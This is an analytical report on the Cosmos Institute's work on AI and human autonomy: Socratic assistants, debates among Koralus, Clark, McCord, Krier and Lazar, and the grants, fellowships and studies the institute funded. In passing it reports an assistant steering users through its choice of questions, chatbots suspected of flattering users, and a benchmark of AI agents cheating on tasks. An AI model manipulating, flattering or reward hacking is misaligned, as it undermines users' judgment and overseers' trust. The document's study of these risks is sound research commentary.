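Suppose Maya, a hospital nurse, is offered a job at a medical software company that pays more but would take her away from patients. An ordinary assistant would compare the jobs and recommend one, while Koralus's assistant would ask her questions. If thirty questions are relevant and Maya has patience for five, the assistant has to choose from 142,506 possible sets. All the questions are fair, but those about what she would miss on the ward favour staying, and those about her mortgage and savings favour leaving.

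Koralus knows that an assistant can manipulate people through the questions it asks. He requires the assistant itself to seek the truth, and his test is whether Maya would keep her decision if she also considered the questions it left out. The test works if her priorities are already settled. But he also accepts that people partly discover their values while deciding. Five questions about patients might then lead Maya to care most about patients, and five about money might lead her to care most about security. She could keep either decision after considering everything else, so the test would not show which was more truly hers, and whoever designed the assistant would have influenced which one she reached.

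Philosophers have had a similar argument about personal AI advisers in the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, a reply to Matthieu Queloz, reports his objection that personalization and reasoning together with the user are not enough to prevent manipulation by bad actors. It suggests disclosing some of the theory behind an adviser to limit unforeseen nudging. That would help Maya a little, because if she knew that her assistant tended to put meaning before money, she could allow for it. The paper also reports Queloz's worry that such advisers turn political problems into private ones. For example, if nurses' pay is too low, Maya may need a union more than she needs to examine her values.

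Maya may also just want an answer. *The Coasean Singularity?*, an economics chapter on AI agents, assumes that users will accept somewhat worse decisions in exchange for less effort. Koralus can partly answer this, because his assistant need not question everything. Someone who has stocked the fridge with care can take whatever is in it, and an assistant could likewise just suggest dinner, though it should slow down for a career decision. But in the marketplace he wants, it would compete with assistants that simply tell Maya to take the job, and users may well choose the quicker ones.

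Experiments could show whether questioning is worth the effort. Koralus cites one by Thomas Costello and colleagues as an early sign of promise. In it, conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But the researchers had told the model to persuade people, so the result supports well-informed argument more than Socratic questioning. A better experiment would give people an assistant that asks questions, one that gives answers, or no assistant for several weeks, and then have them make new decisions alone. Two of the institute's grantees are studying a related tool that points out hidden assumptions.

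### Clark's Oxford lecture

Clark gave the annual Cosmos lecture at Oxford on 20 May 2026. The HAI Lab (2026) advertised it as "Change is inevitable. Autonomy is not", a talk on keeping "mental autonomy" as AI grows more powerful. Clark (2026) published the text in *Import AI 458* as "Explore the future, or retreat from the present", and most of it is about how fast AI is advancing. He expects AI systems to be able to design their own successors by the end of 2028. He also said that slowing down would probably be good if countries could coordinate it, a position that goes further than McCord's.

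Clark's best evidence on autonomy comes from his newsletter, where he has summarised AI research for ten years. He used the archive to teach an AI system how he finds and charts data. It then read a few hundred papers and made twenty more graphs, some based on work he had never seen. He felt this gave him more power to direct himself. It probably did, but he had spent a decade learning what a good graph looks like. A beginner with the same tool would have much less to teach it and less ability to judge the results. Clark also predicts that by April 2027 he will make "massive changes" to his career, mostly through discussions with an AI system. This is the same situation as Maya's, and he didn't explain how he would know the decision was his.

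Clark and McCord discussed autonomy more directly in a conversation afterwards, which the Cosmos Institute published. McCord described the "Claude Boys", 13-year-olds who began, as a joke, to do whatever Anthropic's model Claude told them, and then did so in earnest. Clark said this was clearly a problem because everyone needs a part of life in which to make decisions and mistakes. Clark himself takes personal advice from Claude, which has told him to visit his father and to go out and see friends. He thought the advice had worked because he had already reflected on these matters in his own writing. He worries about people who do all their reflecting with AI.

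McCord then argued, for the sake of debate, that people choose so badly that they may have a duty to defer to a wiser system. Clark answered that someone who never makes a mistake of their own is hardly living a human life. His answer explains why Maya might want to choose for herself, but it is a poor defence of a surgeon whose mistakes kill patients. Koralus's argument about learning is a stronger reply. If everybody defers to one system, nobody is left to notice its mistakes. But this reply weakens as AI gets better than people at finding its own errors.

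Clark suggested that if people keep turning to an assistant to discuss a relationship, it might tell them to talk to the humans involved, much as Nintendo reminds players to take a break. One company would be applying this nudge to all its users. McCord did not press him on this, but Clark later called the decision about when to intervene "a deeply frightening policy question". When McCord asked whether Claude makes people think better when it is "not in the room", Clark had no measurement to offer. Anthropic had used Claude to interview 80,000 of its customers about their hopes and fears, and he guessed that the interviews had done them some good.

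### Reforming liberal institutions

The Cosmos Institute justified its research group by arguing that AI makes it easier to write, persuade, investigate and coordinate, so liberal institutions face more activity than their designers planned for. The announcement gave no example, but Wikipedia is a good one. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) reports that AI crawlers now use 50% more of Wikipedia's bandwidth while human page views have fallen. Volunteers built Wikipedia through the kind of civic association Tocqueville admired, and fewer readers probably means fewer future volunteers.

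In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier proposes replacing some regulation with bargaining. The argument starts from the economist Ronald Coase's point that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if making a deal cost nothing. Finding everyone affected, negotiating and enforcing the result normally costs too much, so governments make blunt rules. Personal AI agents could greatly reduce these costs. Suppose the driver of a diesel truck would save $4 by using a street with 60 households. If the households' agents ask for 5 cents each, the driver pays $3 and uses the street. At 10 cents each, the total would be $6, so the driver goes another way. A family whose child has asthma can ask for more, and a woman in labour passes free.

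One reader told the Cosmos Institute that this would favour the rich, who could afford better agents. Poor families might also accept less money for the same harm, because they need it more. Krier anticipates such objections, saying that thousands of residents could bargain as a bloc and that some matters, such as the character of a neighbourhood, should go to an equal vote. But somebody has to decide which matters people may bargain over and which they must vote on, and bargaining can't settle that. His agents would gather the scattered knowledge that Hayek valued, but the neighbours would get none of the practice in self-government that Tocqueville thought free people need.

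Lazar draws a firmer line, arguing with Cuéllar (2025) that citizens cannot hand over setting agendas, forming a common will or making the final choice without losing what makes democracy worthwhile. In *Navigating the AGI Reckoning*, an overview of his lab's research, he warns that governments may centralise power to deal with AI's worst risks, among which he now firmly includes extinction. He wants "agent advocates" that defend a user's rights, in place of "platform agents". Krier would often go around the state, but Lazar wants to repair it by using AI to improve public services, since he thinks many democratic worries would fade if bureaucracies worked well.

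Hall studies how to restrain the powerful. In an extract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI and Constitutions, from My Hoover Institution Colleague Andy Hall* (2026), he says he studies constitutional design and helped Meta set up outside oversight of its content decisions. He applied the same concern to AI companies, and to the constitution Anthropic wrote for Claude, in Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026). His lab tests frontier models and runs trials of new forms of governance, according to the Hoover Institution, and one of its benchmarks measures how models respond to authoritarian requests. Such tests are useful, but a company can retrain its model or rewrite its constitution, so somebody outside the company must be able to act on a bad result. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A ‘Radical’ Lab Races to Study AI’s Impact on Democracy*, Hall says government may react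 too late.

### Where the principles conflict

People can freely choose to give up their own judgment. In one of Krier's examples, a health insurer lowers a customer's premium if she lets an agent discourage her from buying sugary food. Koralus had asked who would privately choose an agent that showed them warnings they disliked. A customer like Krier's would, because the insurer pays her to. Nobody should stop her if autonomy means freedom from outside control, but if it means exercising one's own judgment, the arrangement may slowly weaken her autonomy.

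McCord wrote on the Cosmos Institute blog that freely choosing submission is quite different from never having had the choice. That is true at the start, but after ten years of dependence a person may no longer be able to reconsider. Mill addressed the extreme case in *On Liberty*, arguing that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery because the sale would destroy the freedom that was supposed to justify it. By that reasoning, builders could let users depend on AI as much as they liked, provided it stayed easy for users to stop.

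Truth-seeking can also clash with decentralization. If communities choose their own inquiry complexes, a sect can leave out every question that casts doubt on its doctrine, and its members' beliefs will look stable. Koralus limits the idea to communities of truth-seekers, but then someone has to judge which communities qualify. McCord admits that a similar conflict arises at the level of nations, because a country's right to govern itself may protect a government that suppresses its citizens' autonomy. He says the principles must "travel together", but he doesn't say which should take priority when they conflict.

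The most practical conflict is over who supplies the tools. Krier expects many personal agents to be built on a few foundation models, and Koralus warns that models trained on the same data can share weaknesses. Millions of people could then have their own assistants and still depend on three or four companies. McCord is wary of a few actors "hard-coding their anthropology" into society, and Koralus, in *Will AI Kill Our Freedom To Think?*, calls for transparency and competition. For competition to work, users would need to be able to move their assistant's memory to a rival service, and platforms would need to admit other companies' agents. A dominant company has little reason to allow either. Governments made phone companies let customers keep their numbers and could impose a similar rule here, but McCord considers regulation the wrong default. Without regulation, decentralization would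 depend on dominant companies voluntarily accepting limits on their power.

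## What the grants, fellowships and research have produced

The HAI Lab cites precedents for philosophy-to-code, its plan to turn ideas such as autonomy into software. Bertrand Russell's work on mathematical knowledge eventually led to Alan Turing's definition of a universal computer, and Michael Bratman's theory of practical reason influenced the design of software agents and, through them, of spacecraft. But these ideas took years or decades to reach a machine, and Russell wasn't trying to build one. The institute wants to turn philosophy into software deliberately, and usually gives people 90 days to do so.

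### The grants

Cosmos Grants usually pay $1,000 to $10,000 for a working prototype. As in Cowen's Emergent Ventures, applicants need no credentials and face little paperwork. In 2026 they could expect a decision in about four weeks, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants are back!*. Alex Komoroske, Zoe Weinberg and Darren Zhu run the programme, and Jason Zhao helped them until late 2025. The institute's *Introducing the First Cohort of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners* lists the criteria for one round as clarity of purpose, technical feasibility and a commitment to truth-seeking. It reports "hundreds of applications" but gives no acceptance rate.

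Much of the early money went to writers and artists. The Cosmos Institute's *Announcing Cosmos Grants* lists among the first grantees the essayist Jason Crawford, two artists designing a game in which players grow real organisms, and Johnathan Bi, who was making lectures on the Great Books. Bi calls himself a founding member of Cosmos, so at least one grant went to someone close to the institute. The next round, listed in *Announcing the Second Cohort of Cosmos Grants*, supported Seth Lazar's work on AI agents and essays by Ari Schulman, editor of The New Atlantis, which published Snell's criticism of McCord.

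In May 2025 the institute and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group, opened a $1 million programme for open-source AI that supports truth-seeking. FIRE (2025) said the $1 million consisted of cash and computing credits from Prime Intellect, a company with a platform for decentralized AI development, but did not say how much was cash. It suggested projects such as an arena where AI models debate before a live audience and a tamper-proof log of a model's answers. Tewodros Berhanu, a 2026 grantee, is building something similar to the log.

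| Round | Projects | Tracks |
|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 19 | General |
| Second | 25 | General |
| August 2025, with FIRE | 27 | Truth-seeking |
| August 2025, other grants | 14 | 8 general, 6 from the Oxford seminar |
| Late 2025, with FIRE | 20 (24 people) | 14 truth-seeking, 6 general |
| 2026 | 80 | 40 autonomy, 33 truth-seeking, 7 from the Oxford seminar |

The first five lists name 105 projects, consistent with the "100+ projects" claimed in the Cosmos Institute's *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*. The 2026 round brings the total to 185. If every award fell within the usual range, the whole programme has cost between $185,000 and $1.85 million, with the 74 truth-seeking projects accounting for at most $740,000. So the partners have not yet spent the $1 million they announced, unless some awards were much larger or the computing credits were additional to the awards.

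The 2026 projects are mostly software, benchmarks and experiments, and a few come close to the Socratic assistant Koralus wants. Nayel Kaddar is building a clinical AI that asks patients about their values, and Sonnet Xu is building a medical assistant that asks what patients care about before it recommends a treatment. Andrea Álvarez Marín is building an index to measure whether legislators who use AI keep their independent judgment. Decentralization, the institute's third principle, has no track of its own, but some projects support it. For example, Branton DeMoss and Simon Bührer are compressing neural networks so they can run on personal hardware.

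A smaller track, described in the Cosmos Institute's *Cosmos Grants*, pays for AI tools that scholars use in their research, typically less than $5,000 each. The institute runs it with the Institute for Humane Studies, which supports classical liberal academics.

### The fellowships and seminars

A Cosmos Fellowship pays $75,000 a year, prorated for shorter stays, and covers travel. A year-long fellowship therefore costs as much as seven or eight of the largest ordinary grants. Many fellows have worked at the HAI Lab, whose own posts are unpaid. The lab offers associates desk space, library access and discussion groups, but tells them to find funding elsewhere. They can apply to the institute, which decides separately from the lab.

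Two of the first four fellows, Ryan Othniel Kearns and Vincent Wang-Maścianica, have published research with the lab. Wang-Maścianica also met the co-founder of his AI startup at one of its events. Joel Lehman, a later fellow who used to work at OpenAI, is working on a theory of "machine virtue". He argues that AI systems now act as therapists, friends and reporters without the virtues that people need to fill those roles well.

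Tianyi Alex Qiu, the current fellow, hopes AI models that can resolve their own contradictions will help users resolve theirs. A model might contradict itself, for instance, by calling a law unjust in one answer and defending the principle behind it in the next. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*, Qiu describes a related aim, to put "reflective equilibrium" into practice between people and AI. Philosophers use that term for a state in which someone's principles and particular judgments fit together. A consistent model would be easier to argue with, though it could still be wrong.

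The Cosmos Institute says that Qiu won a best paper award in 2025 and that 20,000 researchers have downloaded his earlier software, ProgressGym. The award came before the fellowship, so it is better evidence of how well the institute picks people than of what its money does for them.

The seminars are cheaper and harder to judge. By July 2025 the institute had held five that year, with Oxford, the Aspen Institute, the Liberty Fund, St John's College and the Edge Esmeralda gathering, according to its *Truth-seeking AI Accelerates* (2025). It published the Oxford syllabus and the Liberty Fund reading list, both of which anyone can reuse. The Oxford seminar has also brought in grantees for 13 projects in two years.

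### Testing models with a theory of human reasoning

The clearest example of turning philosophy into code is PyETR, an open-source program based on Koralus's theory of human reasoning. According to the theory, people treat a statement containing "or" as a question and hastily take the next fact as a clue to the answer. For example, if people hear that a woman is either quiet and clever or tall and athletic, and then that she is quiet, many will conclude that she is clever. But she could be quiet, tall and athletic without being clever. In a similar puzzle about playing cards, 60% of people drew the wrong conclusion.

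*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 language models on 383 problems, generated with PyETR, on which the theory predicts a mistake. The models' general ability was measured by their Chatbot Arena scores, which come from people's votes between pairs of answers. The more capable models did no better on these problems, but a larger share of their mistakes were the human ones that the theory predicts. The correlation between ability and this share was 0.36 (p = 0.0265), where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly. Reversing the order of the premises made many models commit fewer of these fallacies, and premise order affects people too.

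A correlation of 0.36 is modest, and Richardson and colleagues do not claim that greater ability causes the pattern. Their problems involve only simple properties, such as being quiet, not relations between things. They also capped the amount of thinking that reasoning models could do, which may have hurt the best ones. "Human" answers are those the theory predicts people would give, and the theory's author directs the lab and co-wrote the paper. Still, the finding is awkward for anyone who wants an AI Socrates, because a tutor that shares its pupil's fallacies will have trouble pointing them out. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the lab could test them cheaply with the same program, since the original test used less than $1,000 of computing.

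In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) took up the broader problem of whether benchmark scores measure the abilities that researchers say they do. Larger models tend to do better on almost everything, so a statistical method that looks for a common ability behind many scores may detect little more than size. Kearns built a statistical model in which size influences ability, and ability and measurement error determine scores. On results from a public leaderboard, it fitted the data more parsimoniously than the method psychologists use and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the method computer scientists use. The thesis is useful to people who test AI but only distantly related to human autonomy.

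### Do models change their minds for good reasons?

Qiu's 2025 grant was for training models to avoid getting stuck in their beliefs. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025), of which Qiu is joint first author, offers a way to measure the problem. The measure is based on a rule of probability. Someone who can predict that further thought will make them more confident should be more confident now. So across many questions, a rational thinker's starting belief should not predict which way that belief will move.

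The researchers had a second AI model read each chain of reasoning and estimate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the first model believed its answer at each stage. They then fitted a line:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant

M, the Martingale Score, should be about zero for a rational thinker. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. If M is 0.1, the average change in a belief that starts at 80% will be 5 percentage points higher than the average change in one that starts at 30%, because 0.1 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.05.

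He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, on contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on decisions about whether a conference should accept a paper. When a model reasoned alone, 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject gave a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for the Reddit opinions. Telling models to think critically hardly helped, lowering the overall average only from 0.075 with no instruction to 0.072.

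Debate between two copies of a model did better on forecasting questions than on paper decisions. When the copies argued opposite sides of a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. Debate did not help with paper decisions, where all 18 scores were positive and 11 were significant. The open debate Mill favoured may therefore work better on questions that events will settle, though two copies of one model are not the varied opponents he had in mind.

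A model can also get a positive score when its reasoning improves its answer. It might start at 60% out of caution when the evidence already supports 80%, and then move predictably to 80%. To see whether the score tracks real errors, He and colleagues compared it with the accuracy of the forecasts and found that higher scores went with worse forecasts. They could not show the same for paper decisions, and the Reddit opinions have no agreed right answers. The score is a useful warning sign, and is best supported for forecasting. The paper leaves for later the training method that Qiu's grant was meant to develop.

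### Comparing chatbots with citizens' deliberation

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied people rather than models in *DeliberationBench*, the work that bears most directly on the institute's concerns. They wanted to tell a chatbot's good influence from bad without first deciding which political opinions are correct. Their standard is the deliberative poll, in which randomly chosen citizens read balanced material, discuss it in small groups and question experts, and pollsters record their opinions before and after. If a chatbot shifts opinions in the same direction as a deliberative poll did, the researchers count that in the chatbot's favour.

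The researchers recruited 4,088 Americans and assigned each one of six chatbots and one of 12 topics, covering 65 policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls. Three-quarters discussed their topic with the chatbot, and the rest talked to it about travel. About 44% of those who discussed a topic said their views had changed. The discussion group's average shifts resembled those in the deliberative polls, both on American politics (p = 0.02) and on rules for chatbots (p = 0.01). The travel group's shifts did not, so using a chatbot does not by itself explain the result.

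In the original polls, deliberation had also narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale. The gap was practically unchanged after the chatbot conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots flatter users by agreeing with them, but they did not test this.

The six chatbots also had much the same effect on opinions, even though users rated the conversations quite differently. This matters for decentralization because a choice of suppliers may not diversify the influences on people's thinking.

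The benchmark's main weakness is that it compares where opinions end up, while autonomy depends on how people reach them. A chatbot that moved people in the approved direction with invented statistics would pass. Hewitt and colleagues concede that similar shifts may come from different mechanisms, and advise developers against training models to match the benchmark. The deliberative polls also date from 2019 to 2023, involved only Americans and relied on experts to choose the reading. Even so, the researchers tested a philosophical question with thousands of people and have published their code and data.

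### The institute's claims of impact

The Cosmos Institute says that work it backed has appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, at the language model conference COLM, and at IEEE, the engineering association. The ICML claim is correct, since the 2026 proceedings include *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), a project from the first truth-seeking round that tested how often AI agents cheat on their tasks. For IEEE, the institute cites Caitlin Morris's research on the social side of learning, which was part of her doctorate at MIT. The institute also credits its 2025 fellows with papers at NeurIPS, another leading conference, but it does not name those papers or the one at COLM.

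It is also hard to say how much of this work the institute made possible. In their paper, He and colleagues thank three other funders, including Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with effective altruism. Hewitt and colleagues received money from the Institute for Humane Studies and from the Future of Life Foundation, a sister organisation of the group behind the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Paying 4,088 participants even $3 each would have cost more than $12,000, more than an ordinary Cosmos grant. So two of the best studies on the institute's list also relied on money from the camp that McCord calls pessimist. The two sides evidently support more of the same research than his 2024 essay would suggest.

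Some grantees have started organisations. The institute says that Paul de Font-Reaulx co-founded Sophron Research, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, after his work on DeliberationBench. Cheng-Wei Hu turned a tool that converts text into diagrams into a learning app, Wondering, which reached second place on Product Hunt, a site where people vote for new products. That ranking measures interest at launch and is weak evidence that the app helps people learn. The institute also says that researchers have used work it backed in medical trials, but it doesn't name the trials or the projects, so outsiders can't check the claim.

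The institute also doesn't say how many of its prototypes people still use. Its grants page describes six successes, chosen from more than 100 projects. One of them, Campus, helped people plan ambitious projects, but its maker has since written a retrospective and started a different company. Another, Priori, shows users the choices hidden in an AI's answer, such as its tone and the values it assumes, and lets them adjust each one. Its maker has accepted a Cosmos Fellowship and is studying with another grantee, Cathy Fang, how the tool affects autonomy. The institute could learn more from that study than from another prototype, because the study tests whether a tool built to protect people's judgment does so.

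There is less evidence that the institute has influenced AI companies. It says that early prototypes led to "adopted benchmarks" and "demos for frontier AI labs", but doesn't name the benchmarks, the labs or any product that changed as a result. One grantee won an OpenAI contest for finding weaknesses in models, but the institute doesn't say whether OpenAI fixed the weakness. The most concrete case is a benchmark on authoritarian requests made by Andrew Hall's lab. The institute says Anthropic cited the benchmark when evaluating its frontier models, but does not claim to have paid for it.

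The institute's grant pages do not cite an outside evaluation, though one would not be hard to organise. An evaluator could ask the people behind all 105 projects from before 2026 which tools still work, who uses them, and what they would have done without the money. The institute could also give the evaluator the names of applicants who narrowly missed a grant. If those applicants had built and published about as much as the winners after a year, the grants probably made little difference.
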